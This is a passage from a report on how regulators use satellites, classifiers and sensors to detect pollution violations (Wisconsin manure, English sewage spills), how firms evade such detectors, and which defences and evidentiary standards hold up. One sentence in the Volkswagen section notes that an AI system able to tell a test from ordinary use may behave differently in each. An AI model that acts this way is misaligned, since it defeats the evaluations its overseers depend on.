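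Farms can also spread manure just before the ban. The trial confirmed that some did, and of the 27 events with January dates, images placed seven between 30 January and 1 February. It is less certain that the ban caused this. The researchers took a preliminary look at detections from earlier winters and saw no sign of a rush in late January. If farms did shift their spreading to January, the rule could make runoff worse by concentrating the manure in a few days. Thirty years of Green Bay snowfall records show no change around 1 February, so manure spread the day before lies on much the same snow as manure spread after the ban starts.

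Farmers could avoid detection by spreading manure under cloud, but there is no evidence that they do so on purpose. Cloud and other image faults leave about one usable image a week for each farm. Of the 34 spreading events that ELPC's volunteers came across, 13 were inside the monitored area but were not detected, and 12 of those did not appear in any available image. Avoiding the satellite would take more luck for these farmers than for Punjab's, who can burn after the overpass. Manure stays visible on snow for days, so the cloud would have to last until fresh snow fell or the old snow melted. Another 14 of the 34 events were outside the monitored area, which suggests that hauling manure farther from the barns would be an easier way to avoid detection, though it costs money.

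At least one of the farmers DNR caught, Brad Krueger, hadn't known about the satellites. The 2023 trial is therefore weak evidence of what farms would do if they expected to be watched. Krueger told Goldstein that knowing about them wouldn't necessarily change how he operates.

### Farmers' objections

Krueger milks about 770 cows, 56 above the threshold for the ban, and one of his employees spread manure in February. A neighbour with 700 cows could have done the same without breaking the ban. Several farmers told Goldstein that they objected less to the satellites than to this difference in treatment, which they consider unfair. Krueger also wanted a person to verify every detection, and DNR and the researchers agree.

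Others were uneasy about being watched. Don Weiss, whose farm also spread manure that February, said that satellite images felt like a violation of his privacy but that farmers have to follow the rules. Mark Zinke, who keeps more than 1,300 cows and uses satellite data himself, was resigned to it. Uvaas spent a lot of time convincing farmers that the satellites did not belong to DNR. Planet Labs sells its images to anyone, with subscriptions starting at $10,000 a year, so a ban on official use would not stop an advocacy group or a neighbour from looking. According to Handan-Nader and colleagues, one town passed an ordinance restricting the use of satellite "sweeps" in place of field inspections.

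The researchers answer privacy concerns by arguing that CAFOs already have to report their spreading, that inspectors can visit at any time, and that many of the fields are in public view. US courts have also generally allowed officials to look at open fields from the air. At 3 metres per pixel, the images can show a streak of manure but not a person.

This answer is good for farms with permits but weaker for their smaller neighbours, which never agreed to report their spreading. The images cover their fields too, and they accounted for 23 of the 37 events left after excluding those that DNR dated to before February. DNR contacted some of them to ask about manure that they had a right to spread. Kit Rodolfa, RegLab's research director, said that researchers should not decide on their own where to draw the line.

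## Unreported sewage spills in England found in treatment-works data

The Wisconsin detector used satellite images that anyone can buy. In England, outsiders found hundreds of likely sewage spills in data that a water company had recorded about its own treatment works.

### When a spill is legal

Many English sewers carry sewage and rainwater in the same pipe, and heavy rain can bring more water to a treatment works than it can handle. The works diverts the excess into storm tanks. If the tanks fill, they overflow into a river, releasing sewage that has been partly screened but not treated.

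Under the company's permit, only rain or melting snow can justify using the tanks. The works must keep treating at least a fixed minimum flow while the tanks fill or overflow, and it must send their contents for treatment as soon as it has room. A spill in dry weather is therefore a likely breach, and so is an "early" spill, which starts while the works is treating less than its minimum.

England's water companies are private and have two main regulators. The Environment Agency enforces the permits, and Ofwat, the economic regulator, can penalise a company that fails in its duty to run its sewers and works properly. Both rely heavily on data that the companies report themselves. Companies have taken their own samples of treated sewage since 2009, and since 2016 they have filed yearly figures from event duration monitors, which record when an overflow starts and stops. *Detection of untreated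 sewage discharges to watercourses using machine learning* (Hammond, Suttie and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 2018 companies reported between 62 and 84 percent of known pollution incidents themselves, and the public and other third parties reported the rest.

To check compliance with the minimum, a regulator needs to know how much sewage goes into treatment. Companies told the researchers that they did not routinely record this because "permits do not require it". Many works measured only the treated water flowing out, so the researchers used that instead, although outflow data might not satisfy a court.

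### The shape of a spill day

The flow out of a treatment works normally follows household routines. It is low at night, peaks after mid-morning and has a smaller peak in the evening. When a works is overloaded, the excess goes to the tanks and the river, and the outflow stays nearly flat. The shape of a day's flow can therefore reveal a spill that nobody recorded.

Hammond and colleagues used England's right of access to environmental information to obtain records for two treatment works run by the same unnamed company. One served the equivalent of about 7,600 people and the other 47,000. The records ran from 2009 to March 2020 and covered more than 8,000 days, each with 96 readings of the outflow. The company also supplied data from working spill monitors for 917 days from December 2018. The researchers labelled the 214 days on which the tanks overflowed for at least three hours as "spill"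 days and the other 703 as "normal".

The researchers first reduced each day's 96 readings to a few numbers that describe how its curve differs from the average. One of these numbers mostly measured flatness and was a fairly good spill detector by itself. They then trained support vector machines, classifiers that look for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups. They tried 20 versions for each works and flagged a day only if the best three all classified it as a spill.

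The best versions of the classifier had an AUC of 0.97 at the smaller works and 0.96 at the larger, out of a possible 1. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers used them to choose the best versions. The classifier agreed with the spill monitor 93 percent of the time in a more reliable test, which used 87 days of data from the larger works in spring 2020 that had been kept out of training.

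A classifier trained on data from one treatment works did badly at the other, even after the researchers adjusted for size. Each of England's roughly 3,800 works, or at least each type of works, may need its own classifier and its own reliable spill records for training.

### Ten years of earlier records

The researchers ran the classifiers on 7,160 earlier days for which the company had reported no spill. The classifiers flagged 926 of those days, 640 at the smaller works and 286 at the larger.

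Storm-tank alarms corroborated 455 of the 926 flagged days. The smaller works had an alarm throughout the period, but it did not corroborate 313 of the days flagged there. That alarm was an unreliable float switch, so either it or the classifier could have been wrong on those days. In the labelled data, the classifiers wrongly flagged about 5 percent of normal days at the smaller works and 2 percent at the larger. At those rates, roughly 220 of the 926 flagged days would be false positives, although some of these might be real spills that lasted less than three hours.

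Unreported spills were not necessarily hidden, because before the monitors were installed, a company did not have to report a spill that its permit allowed. Two patterns in the data are evidence of illegal spills. At the smaller works, 141 of the 274 spills recorded by the monitor began early, when the outflow was below 80 percent of the required minimum. The larger works had no such spills, but it sometimes spilled for days with little or no rain, probably because groundwater was seeping into the sewers. The Environment Agency does not accept groundwater as a justification.

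The longest of these spills lasted, almost without a break, from 21 December 2013 to 22 February 2014. On more than 20 of those days, less than 2 millimetres of rain fell. A member of the public twice reported sewage fungus, a growth that harms fish, and Agency staff who visited on 6 February found it along 1.5 kilometres of the river. They classed the incident as serious, but nobody was prosecuted. The Agency already knew about the pollution while it was happening, so better detection would have changed little.

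One of the researchers chaired Windrush Against Sewage Pollution, a campaign group that later accused seven companies of thousands of illegal spills between 2017 and 2021. The Agency did not comment on the group's count in its reply, which the environment ministry, Defra, published in a post titled *Windrush Against Sewage Pollution report on illegal sewage spills* (2022). The post said that companies must report every spill, permitted or not, and that action would be taken against any that had not done so.

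### Investigations and penalties

The Environment Agency and Ofwat both opened investigations in November 2021, after new checks led companies to admit that they might be releasing sewage without permission (Environment Agency, 2021). Ofwat says the companies explained that they might not be treating as much sewage as they should. Hammond and colleagues had inferred the same fault at the smaller works earlier that year.

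The Environment Agency's investigation is its largest ever, covering more than 2,200 treatment works (Environment Agency, 2022). Because it is a criminal investigation, the Agency must prove offences beyond reasonable doubt. Its possible witnesses include academics and citizen science projects (Environment Agency, 2025). Testifying may be outsiders' best way to contribute to enforcement, because British companies have no duty to respond to a scientist who finds spills with a classifier, as US companies did when a certified outsider reported a methane plume. The investigation led to the conviction of Anglian Water in 2024 (Environment Agency, 2024) but was still under way a year later.

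Ofwat has imposed larger sums. It can fine a company up to 10 percent of its turnover, and in August 2024 it proposed fines of £104 million for Thames Water (9 percent of turnover), £47 million for Yorkshire Water and £17 million for Northumbrian Water, according to LBC's *Water firms face £168m in fines for 'catalogue of failure'*. Yorkshire's case ended in March 2025 with a £40 million enforcement package, Ofwat (2025) told Parliament. By July 2026 fines and packages across the industry came to more than £300 million, according to Babu's *Severn Trent Water breached wastewater duties, UK watchdog says*. The latest sum is £280,000, which Ofwat provisionally accepted from a Severn Trent subsidiary in October, according to Reuters' *UK water regulator finds Severn Trent unit breached wastewater obligations* (2026).

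Action over individual spills takes longer and costs companies less. In February 2026, the Environment Agency accepted Severn Trent's offer to pay £700,000 to two river charities over unauthorised discharges from one works in November 2020 and February 2021. The pace may be picking up, since the Agency opened 96 criminal investigations into water companies in about a year from April 2025, according to Rigley in *Nearly 100 criminal probes into water firms over pollution*.

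### A monitor on every overflow

In 2020, water companies filed monitor data for about 70 percent of overflows. Every overflow in England had a monitor by the end of 2023, and companies have had to publish the readings in near real time since January 2025, according to the Environment Agency's *Bathing Season 2025 storm overflow EDM data analysed* (2025).

The monitors recorded 291,492 spills in 2025, 35 percent fewer than in 2024. The Environment Agency's *Fewer and shorter storm overflow spills in 2025, new monitoring data shows* attributes much of the fall to dry weather. The Rivers Trust adds that companies were not due to start improving most overflows until early 2026, so new equipment cannot account for much of the fall.

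When every overflow has a working monitor, no classifier is needed to infer that a spill happened. It is harder to decide which spills were illegal, and outsiders are now doing this with the companies' data. Peter Hammond later analysed records from more than 200 Thames Water works for 2021 to 2025. He counted 39,404 spills, at least 8,499 of them illegal, and found illegal spills at almost 90 percent of the works, according to *Scale of illegal pollution by Britain's biggest water company revealed* (2026). Thames Water did not address the count in its reply, which said that river health was "a key focus" and that the company was carrying out its biggest upgrade in 150 years.

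Others use simpler methods. In *Sewage discharges in England*, the campaign group Surfers Against Sewage compared spills with the weather and counted 187,000 hours of discharges on dry days in 2025. Sewers can keep draining after the rain stops, so some of those hours may be legal, depending on how the group defines a dry day. Daniel Walls, a sixth-form student, built WaterWatch, a site that tracks every company's overflows. Eades (2026) used it in *Do “storm overflows” operate in dry weather* to show overflows running in July 2026, when England had had about 1 millimetre of rain.

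The Environment Agency also uses the monitors to decide where to inspect, but the example it gives involves no machine learning. The agency's *What are the 2024 EDM annual returns* (2025) describes how officers noticed that a pumping station in Hampshire was discharging unusually often, visited it and found that it was breaching its permit. Ranking sites by spill count is enough to find a station like that, and a classifier would be more useful for checking the monitors.

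### Gaps in the record

Spill monitors record how long a spill lasts but not its volume, so they can't distinguish a small spill from a large one of the same length. They also aren't subject to the same checks and maintenance rules as certified flow meters, and Envirotech Online's *Monitoring the flow* argues that their data are rightly marked as only indicative. Yorkshire Water's *How do we monitor our storm overflows?* warns that its monitors are sensitive and sometimes give wrong readings. The company in Hammond and colleagues' study had to reposition its monitors at least once at every works the researchers asked about, and it considered the data from before December 2018 unreliable.

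In their yearly return to the Agency, companies give a reason if a monitor covered less than 90 percent of the period. A monitor can therefore be out of action for 36 days a year without an explanation, long enough to miss a spill like the roughly 30-day one at the larger works in November 2019. The market in Surat charged plants for missing readings at a high assumed rate, whereas companies in England only have to give a reason.

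The Environment Agency checks water companies' returns. In August 2026 it published revised figures for Anglian Water after routine quality checks, and Northumbrian Water corrected one site's spill data, according to the Agency's *Event Duration Monitoring* (2026).

### Whether companies measured less

Hammond's findings depended on records that companies had kept and handed over, and led to accusations against those companies. A company that measured less, or measured badly, would give its critics less evidence.

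The most serious evidence that a company manipulated measurements is an allegation that no court has yet decided. The Environment Agency is prosecuting four former Southern Water employees, including a former chief executive, for conspiracy to defraud. It alleges that between 2012 and 2017 they manipulated the self-monitoring tests by arranging artificial "no-flow" events at treatment works, so that there was no outflow to sample (*EA commences criminal proceedings against Southern Water*, July 2026). The company faces separate charges of breaching its permits.

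If the allegation is true, the motive was to pass the regulator's tests. The alleged conduct ended more than three years before Hammond and colleagues published their study, so it can't have been a reaction to outsiders' detectors. The Agency has since closed the loophole described in the allegation. Companies must now reschedule a sample if there is no flow, Agency staff accompany some of the samplers, and this year the Agency began taking its own samples to compare with the companies' results.

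There is little evidence that companies disclosed or measured less because of outside scrutiny. Hammond and colleagues describe a "protracted" series of requests for data, with different procedures at each company and a legal deadline of 20 working days that can double. At the smaller works, flow readings from March to June 2020 were unusable because they were zero or close to it more than half the time. The permit allows only 37 days a year of missing or suspicious data. A broken meter during the first pandemic lockdown would explain this as well as concealment would. The Environment Agency's *How the EA uses its enforcement powers* (2024) says that criminal investigations can take longer depending on how well companies co-operate in providing data, but any defendant's lawyer might advise delay.

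However, by 2021 two companies had put some of their flow and spill data online, and the company in the study co-operated with the researchers. The Environment Act 2021 now also requires companies to monitor water quality upstream and downstream of their overflows, with completion due by 2035, according to UKCEH's *Storm overflows*.

Ofwat has also rewarded openness at least once. It found that Severn Trent had breached its duties but did not fine the company. The Water Report says Ofwat commended Severn Trent for finding problems before the case opened and for supplying evidence of its own failures. Shareholders had already spent £98 million on improvements, so a company could not earn the same treatment by disclosure alone. By contrast, executives who cover up illegal spills face up to two years in prison under a 2025 law, according to the UK government.

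Water companies could be more tempted to undercount spills if the Environment Agency puts spill limits into permits, as it plans to do according to the Office for Environmental Protection's *OEP publishes reports on investigation into regulation of Combined Sewer Overflows*. Officers now use a monitor's count mostly to decide where to look, but under a limit the count itself could establish a breach, so a company would benefit more from a faulty monitor. The government has promised to replace self-monitoring with a more automated system open to the public. In November 2026, MPs on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee asked for "sufficient verification of data supplied by companies" in *Reforming the water sector*.

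The 2021 classifier could provide part of that verification. The outflow meter and the spill monitor are separate instruments, so inspectors would have reason to visit a works if its outflow goes flat on a day when the monitor records no spill. To hide the spill, a company would have to falsify both records consistently or, more easily, leave a gap in one of them.

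## How the regulated adapted, and which designs held up

Evasion depends on who controls the measurements and on the consequences of being caught. Hiding a sewage spill from two instruments is much harder than lighting a stubble fire a few hours later to avoid detection. The table compares the cases on both factors and lists the response and the strength of the evidence for it.

| Case | Sensor or model | Who controls the data | Penalty | Observed response | Strength of evidence |
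|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hazardous-waste inspections | Model that ranks sites | EPA, partly from firms' own records | About one in nine visits that find a violation | None measured | None on behaviour; the trial counted violations found |
| Methane alerts | Satellites and aircraft | Outside groups | US duty to investigate, suspended in 2025; often none elsewhere | Some repairs, much silence, lobbying | Weak for repairs, with no comparison group |
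| Crop fires in Punjab | Satellites with a threshold algorithm | Government institute | Usually Rs 5,000, sometimes a criminal case | Large fires moved to after 3 pm; burnt area fell by about a third | Strong on timing, weaker on area |
| Chinese power plants | Stack monitors | The plant | Once lower for faking than for exceeding the limit; now criminal | Stack readings fell in key regions, satellite readings did not | Moderate, from a handful of plants |
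| Surat particulate market | Stack monitors | The plant and its vendor | Rs 200 per missing permit, backed by a deposit | Emissions fell 20 to 30 percent | Randomised trial, but it relied on the plants' monitors |
| Manure in Wisconsin | Satellite images and a neural network | University lab | Ordinary permit enforcement | Some doubtful dates; no known change in spreading | Weak, from one winter |
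| Sewage in England | Spill monitors and flow meters | Water companies | Up to 10 percent of turnover, plus prosecution | Some companies published more data | Weak; publishing also became a legal duty |

The kind of evasion seems to depend on who owns the instrument. Where the plant owned it, as in China, researchers suspect false data. Where outsiders owned it, as in Punjab, the pollution moved to an hour when it wasn't being monitored. Seven cases that differ in country, industry and penalty can't establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a farmer can't tamper with a satellite, and a power plant can't avoid a probe in its own chimney by waiting until evening. Surat, the only case in which a reading led to a bill without an official deciding to pursue it, also has the best evidence of lower emissions.

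### Which responses researchers have documented

Some firms did cut their pollution, and there is good evidence of this from American coal plants as well as the plants in Gujarat. Slusarewicz and Karplus (2025), in *Changes in the Temporal Targeting of the U.S. National Ambient Air Quality*, studied emissions after EPA classified counties under its revised 2010 sulfur dioxide standard. Generating units cut their emissions in the worst hour of the day by about a third. Average emissions fell too, so the plants weren't just spreading the same pollution over more hours.

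Moving pollution to another time is the best-documented form of evasion, because researchers could often find a second instrument that was running when the first was not. Examples include Punjab's evening fires and the oil that ships discharged after dark in Vollaard's study. Newer evidence comes from the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), which uses independent estimates of fine-particle pollution from 2014 to 2020 to compare days when US air monitors ran with days when they didn't. Pollution was about 9 percent higher on the off days at sites that sample one day in three, and 4 percent higher at sites that normally run every day. The result for sites that sample one day in six was inconclusive.

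The auditors did not accuse any particular firm or agency, and some sites had cleaner air when their monitors were off. EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses. Industry representatives had told the agency that timing production around the monitors wouldn't be worth the expense. That is probably true of power stations, which have to follow demand, but less true of sawmills.

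Most claims that regulated firms move their pollution elsewhere are predictions. Chinese plants could have shifted production to boilers without monitors, and Wisconsin farms could haul manure beyond the area covered by satellite images, but nobody has shown that either did. Venting methane at night is also only a possibility.

Evidence from Iowa's hog farms and the Amazon's small clearings suggests that some operators may deliberately stay below thresholds, but it also has innocent explanations. Nobody has yet shown that US facilities manage their discharges to stay just outside EPA's definition of significant noncompliance.

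Altered data is well documented by the convictions at Tangshan's steel mills, Hino's admission and the audit experiment in Gujarat. But it is still a prediction that firms will doctor records to lower their score in a targeting model, or split one bad release into several reports to mislead a language model.

Firms often dispute attribution, and often with good reason, as in Wisconsin, where the manure was mostly legal. EPA suspended its methane program before many claims of error were on record.

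The oil and gas industry's lobbying against the US methane rules is publicly documented, but the records don't show how much it influenced a government that was already inclined to deregulate. Unlike firms that delay a fire or fake a sample, trade groups that lobby are trying to change the rule itself.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

The clearest case of behaving well only when measured is Volkswagen's diesel cars. On 18 September 2015 EPA accused the company of installing software in them that recognised the official emissions test. The violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the software's inputs as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, which together precisely matched the federal test procedure. A car on laboratory rollers, for instance, can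 run for many minutes without anyone turning the wheel.

Volkswagen's software turned the emission controls fully on during a test. In normal driving it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

An inspector who checked the laboratory's instruments would have found nothing wrong, because the cars were clean during the test. Volkswagen is therefore closer to a factory that cuts its output on monitored days than to a plant that puts its probe in clean air. But the factory loses production every time, while the software costs almost nothing per car once written. The software also relied on the test running the same way every time. EPA and California's regulator found it only after independent analysis, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air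 Act violations*. Within ten days of the accusation, EPA had told carmakers that it would add evaluations to look for such devices, as Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reported. People who monitor AI systems face a related difficulty, because a system that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in each.

### Strategic classification

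Computer scientists have a theory of how people respond to a classifier that judges them. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe it as a game with two moves. First, a decision-maker publishes a classifier, which passes or fails each firm according to its features x, the facts that the classifier uses. Then each firm can change its features from x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). Let G be what the firm gains by passing instead of failing. A firm that would fail looks for the cheapest x′ that passes, and moves there if

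c(x, x′) < G

Otherwise it stays where it is. In their example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do well and starts admitting pupils on that basis, so parents buy books and leave them unread in the attic.

The metal-plating shop can show how this works with two features. Suppose an agency scores shops on w, the number of barrels of waste they dump untreated each month, and r, the number of reports they filed late in the past year. Late reports are in the score because shops that filed late often turned out to be dumping. The agency inspects every shop that scores above 60, where

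score = 5w + 10r

A shop that dumps ten barrels a month and filed four late reports scores 90. Treating one barrel a month costs $2,000 a year, and filing a report on time costs $500. An inspection would cost the shop an expected $15,000 in fines, so G is $15,000. The shop can lower its score to 60 by treating six barrels a month, for $12,000, or by filing three reports on time, for $1,500. Both cost less than G, and the shop files the reports because that is cheaper. This lowers its score by a third but doesn't reduce the waste entering the river.

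Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) make the same distinction between improvement and gaming in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. A response is an improvement only if it changes what the classifier is meant to predict, which here is dumping.

The agency could drop late reports from the score, but the model would then be worse at finding dumpers who hadn't started gaming it. The agency also knows w only from the shop's own samples, so if faking a sample costs $1,000, the shop will fake its samples instead.

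Hardt and colleagues develop another remedy, which is to expect the gaming and set a stricter cutoff. If the agency inspected every shop above 30, the shop would have to file all four reports on time, for $2,000, and also treat four barrels, for $8,000. The total of $10,000 is still less than $15,000, so the shop would pay it and dump less. The stricter cutoff would also bring inspections to cleaner shops, such as one that scores 40 because it dumps two barrels and files three reports late. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and they had estimated the cost of gaming badly.

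Most environmental sensors measure a consequence of pollution, such as a plume or the heat of a fire. Miller and colleagues show that a score based only on a consequence can produce improvement if changing the cause is the cheapest way to change the consequence. An operator whose storage tank has a leaking flange has hardly any cheaper way to remove the plume than tightening the flange. But a farmer can avoid producing heat at 1:30 pm, at no cost, by burning at 5 pm instead. Miller and colleagues also prove that designing a classifier that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause the outcome. A targeting model trained to predict violations doesn't identify which features cause them.

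How firms respond also depends on how much real improvement costs. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), firms close to the threshold choose cheap, uncertain manipulation, and firms further away improve if they can afford to. If improvement is very expensive, every firm that responds manipulates. That fits the Chinese key regions, where some plants might have needed new scrubbers to meet the limit.

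The theory is weaker on costs. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) reports that researchers usually model the cost c as a statistical distance between x and x′, which makes a big change expensive. But moving fires to the evening in Punjab changes the satellite record a lot and costs the farmer little. Anyone applying the theory to a real detector would have to find out what each way of changing the reading costs.

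### A simulation of rules that software can check

Some governments want to write rules as computer code, so that firms and regulators can check compliance automatically. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates how firms might respond. Each run follows 80 artificial firms over 240 periods. In each period, every firm picks one of seven strategies, from doing more than the rule requires to openly breaking it. The firms learn which strategies pay and copy profitable rivals.

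When the rules were easy to compute, 41.1 percent of firms ended up just inside the legal limit, compared with 36.7 percent when the rules were vague. An index of consumer harm also rose, from 0.175 under the vague rules to 0.202. When the rules were updated each time harm or crowding at the limit increased, the index fell only to 0.194 and the crowding hardly fell.

The simulation's costs, profits and harms for each strategy were chosen to make the mechanism visible, not taken from a real sector. "Easy to compute" also stands for several changes at once, including faster copying between firms. When only the measurement became more precise, 37.6 percent of firms settled just inside the limit, so most of the effect comes from the other assumptions. The simulation shows that clearer rules could make gaming easier, but it is not evidence that this happens in practice.

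The simulation also tested a remedy that kept the number of audits the same but made some of them random and added a check on actual harm, which lowered the harm index to 0.177. In a smaller set of runs, removing the randomness raised the index only slightly, to 0.179, while removing the harm check raised it to 0.197. Auditing a third more firms instead gave 0.196.

### A second, independent sensor

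Checking against a second source of data has the best record of any defence in the real cases, since researchers learned almost everything they know about evasion that way. Geostationary satellites revealed Punjab's evening fires, and data from a NASA instrument raised doubts about China's stack readings.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, explain why a second measure helps even when a firm can game each one. Suppose a sewage works has two scores, one from its flow meter and one from its spill monitor. Spending $1,000 on treatment raises both scores by 2 points, while spending it on tampering with one instrument raises that instrument's score by 3. The company gains more from tampering if the regulator looks at one score, but more from treatment if the regulator adds the two together, because treatment then earns 4 points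 and tampering 3. This stops working if tampering is too cheap. If $1,000 of tampering raised a score by 5, the company could split the money between the instruments and gain 2.5 on each, compared with 2 from treatment, and no weighting of the scores would make treatment the better choice.

Satellite data are free, but processing them has a high start-up cost, according to Resources' *Satellites Can Supplement the Clean Air Act's Land-Based Air Monitoring Network*. The NASA instrument in that article also measures each place at about the same time every day, so a factory that pollutes after dark would evade it as easily as Punjab's farmers do. A second sensor is often too coarse to identify the polluter, so the regulator still has to pay for a site visit. EPA agreed to build a tool by January 2026 that would compare data from its fine-particle monitors with independent data. The agency's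 inspector general had found 173 sites where the air was worse when the monitors were off, and 31 of them would no longer meet the national standard if the off days counted.

### Random timing and inspection

Suppose a plant saves $1,000 a day by turning off a filter, and a technician tests its smoke one day in six. If the plant knows the schedule, it runs the filter on test days, and no fine affects what it does on the other five. If the test day is random, the plant has a one-in-six chance of being caught each day it turns the filter off, so any fine above $6,000 makes it cheaper, on average, to leave the filter on.

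Regulators use fixed schedules because they are cheaper than sampling every day. Technicians have to visit filter-based air monitors to collect each sample, and a regular calendar makes the trips easier to organise. Zou cites EPA figures from 1993 that put the yearly cost of a site at about $21,000 for sampling one day in six and $41,000 for daily sampling. Switching some 600 sites to daily sampling would have added about $12 million a year to a network that cost $48 million. States are moving toward daily sampling anyway. The share of fine-particle sites that sample intermittently fell from 58 percent in 2014 to 20 percent in 2023, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General.

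Random inspections also reduce the number of violations found, because they replace better-targeted visits. Real cases provide little evidence on whether this defence works, since the Gujarat experiment, which randomly assigned auditors, changed several things at once.

### Hiding the detector's details

EPA stopped publishing its intermittent monitoring schedule in December 2024, after the inspector general's staff raised concerns. Hiding the dates is easy, but it is a weak defence while sites sample every third day, because anyone who learns one date can work out the later ones. Withholding live readings may do more. In 2017 the Texas regulator gave a company readings from a nearby air monitor every five minutes, and a news organisation reported an allegation that the company used them to adjust its emissions. Oklahoma gave the company's plant there similar access, and withdrew it after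 receiving an allegation of the same kind.

Keeping the rule itself secret is a worse idea. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions, and Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. A large company with consultants would probably learn what raises its score well before a family farm did.

Secrecy can even make the classifier less accurate. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models firms that can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. A number γ between 0 and 1 measures how slowly they forget. In the worst case, the decision-maker can make 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as with a public rule, or ten times as many if γ is 0.9. One reason is that firms responding to an outdated rule change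 their features even when this doesn't help them, which makes different kinds of firm harder to tell apart. Because this is a worst case, a real agency might lose much less accuracy.

Keeping the rules secret also weakens deterrence, because owners like those in Texas can respond only to a score they understand. Agencies would do better to publish the rules and keep their test dates secret.

### Penalising missing data

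State and local governments run the US air-monitoring network, and EPA usually lets each monitor miss up to a quarter of its required samples and ignores the missing days. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, asked whether monitors went offline when officials expected bad air. They began with a monitor in Jersey City that stopped for 13 days in September 2013, when lane closures at the George Washington Bridge were causing huge traffic jams. EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. But between 2007 and 2014, the monitor collected about a third less data on days when the city had issued a pollution alert.

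Mu and colleagues then tested 1,359 monitors and found clusters of monitors with a similar pattern in at least 14 metropolitan areas. EPA officials suggested that local agencies might have been doing maintenance to prepare for the pollution. Mu and colleagues replied that, if so, the maintenance had made the monitors miss the peaks.

American power plants have a much stricter rule for what to report when a monitor fails. Under eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, a plant whose sulfur dioxide monitor works at least 95 percent of the time can fill a gap of up to 24 hours with the average of the hours on either side. For a longer gap, it must report at least the 90th percentile of its last 720 hours of valid readings. The substitute value rises as the monitor becomes less reliable, and a plant whose monitor works less than 80 percent of the time must report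 the maximum potential concentration for its stack.

Plants in emissions markets need permits to cover the emissions figures filled in for missing data, so gaps cost them money. EPA (2021) reports that plants measured 99.4 percent of the required data from 2015 to 2019. Indian refineries, whose gaps cost them little, sent 36 percent of theirs. The American rule for missing data also avoids a flaw in Surat's, which assumed a flat emissions rate for missing weeks that could be lower than a very dirty plant's true emissions.

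Some of the burden falls on honest plants with broken instruments, since EPA acknowledges that the values it substitutes for long gaps are likely to overstate emissions. Regulators also have to handle exceptions, as Gujarat did when plants that had closed for the pandemic were billed for emissions they had not produced. England could adopt a version of the rule by counting each unexplained missing hour at a sewage overflow as an hour of spilling. Companies would then have a strong reason to repair their monitors, but also a reason to invent readings while a monitor was broken, so the Environment Agency would still have to check the readings.

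## Error, proof and appeal

A plant that is charged for missing data can repair its monitor, but a firm cannot fix a satellite or classifier that wrongly flags it. The regulator therefore has to decide how much weight to give a flag. Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the sites it flags if violations are rare.

Suppose a regulator scans 10,000 sites, of which 1 percent, or 100, are breaking the rules. Its detector catches 90 percent of the violators and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. That yields 90 correct flags and 495 wrong ones, so only about 15 percent of the flagged sites are violators, a figure known as the detector's precision. Yet the detector classified 9,495 of the 10,000 sites correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 95 percent accurate.

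The general formula is

precision = v × d / (v × d + (1 − v) × f)

where v is the share of sites in violation, d the share of violators caught and f the share of compliant sites wrongly flagged. With the same detector, precision is 67 percent if a tenth of the sites are in violation and over 99 percent if nine-tenths are. Violations can also be much rarer than 1 percent. In the Wisconsin trial, Rothbacher and colleagues report, staff confirmed manure in only 0.16 percent of the images that the software scanned, and most of that manure was legal.

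A second check removes most of the false positives if its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose the regulator runs the 585 flagged sites through a second, independent detector with the same error rates. It flags 81 of the 90 violators and about 25 of the 495 compliant sites, so precision rises to 77 percent. The regulator now misses 19 violators instead of 10. But if 200 of those compliant sites have a feature that fools both detectors, such as a dark roof, about 215 false positives remain and precision is only 27 percent. A visit, or an instrument that works on a different principle, is therefore a better second check than a newer model trained on the same images.

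False positives weaken deterrence if regulators fine people on the strength of them. Let q be the chance that a compliant firm gets fined anyway. Complying then costs C + q × F, and a firm complies only if

C < (p − q) × F

The plating shop would pay $20,000 to treat its waste and faces a $100,000 fine. It complies when the chance of being fined is 30 percent if it dumps (p) and zero if it treats its waste (q), because dumping then costs an expected $30,000. If q is 15 percent, treating the waste costs an expected $35,000, including fines, so the shop dumps.

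### What a detection can lead to

A flag needs the least accuracy when its only effect is to prompt an inspection. At 15 percent precision, inspectors would find a violation on about 15 visits in 100, compared with one in 100 if they picked sites at random. A wrongly flagged firm loses a day to the inspection. Regulators already act on imperfect tips. Jurkevicius and Hsu cite national data from China in which inspectors could not verify about a quarter of citizens' complaints.

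A detection can also trigger a notice that requires the firm to investigate. EPA's suspended methane program worked this way, and an operator could claim a "demonstrable error" afterwards. In the example, 495 compliant firms would have to pay for an investigation.

Some rules go further and shift the burden of proof, so that the flag stands unless the firm disproves it. The outcome then depends on whether the firm can afford to contest the flag. If 40 percent of the 495 compliant firms give in because contesting costs more than the penalty, the regulator penalises 198 innocent firms, about twice the number of violators.

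A detection can support a fine by itself only if it amounts to proof. Surat's regulator could bill plants from their monitors because the calibrated readings measured what the permits covered. A single flag from the example detector falls far short of "more likely than not", the standard in US civil cases. A flag that passes an independent check might meet that standard, but even its 77 percent probability is well below proof beyond reasonable doubt. A court will also want evidence about the specific site, and a success rate across thousands of other sites does not provide it.

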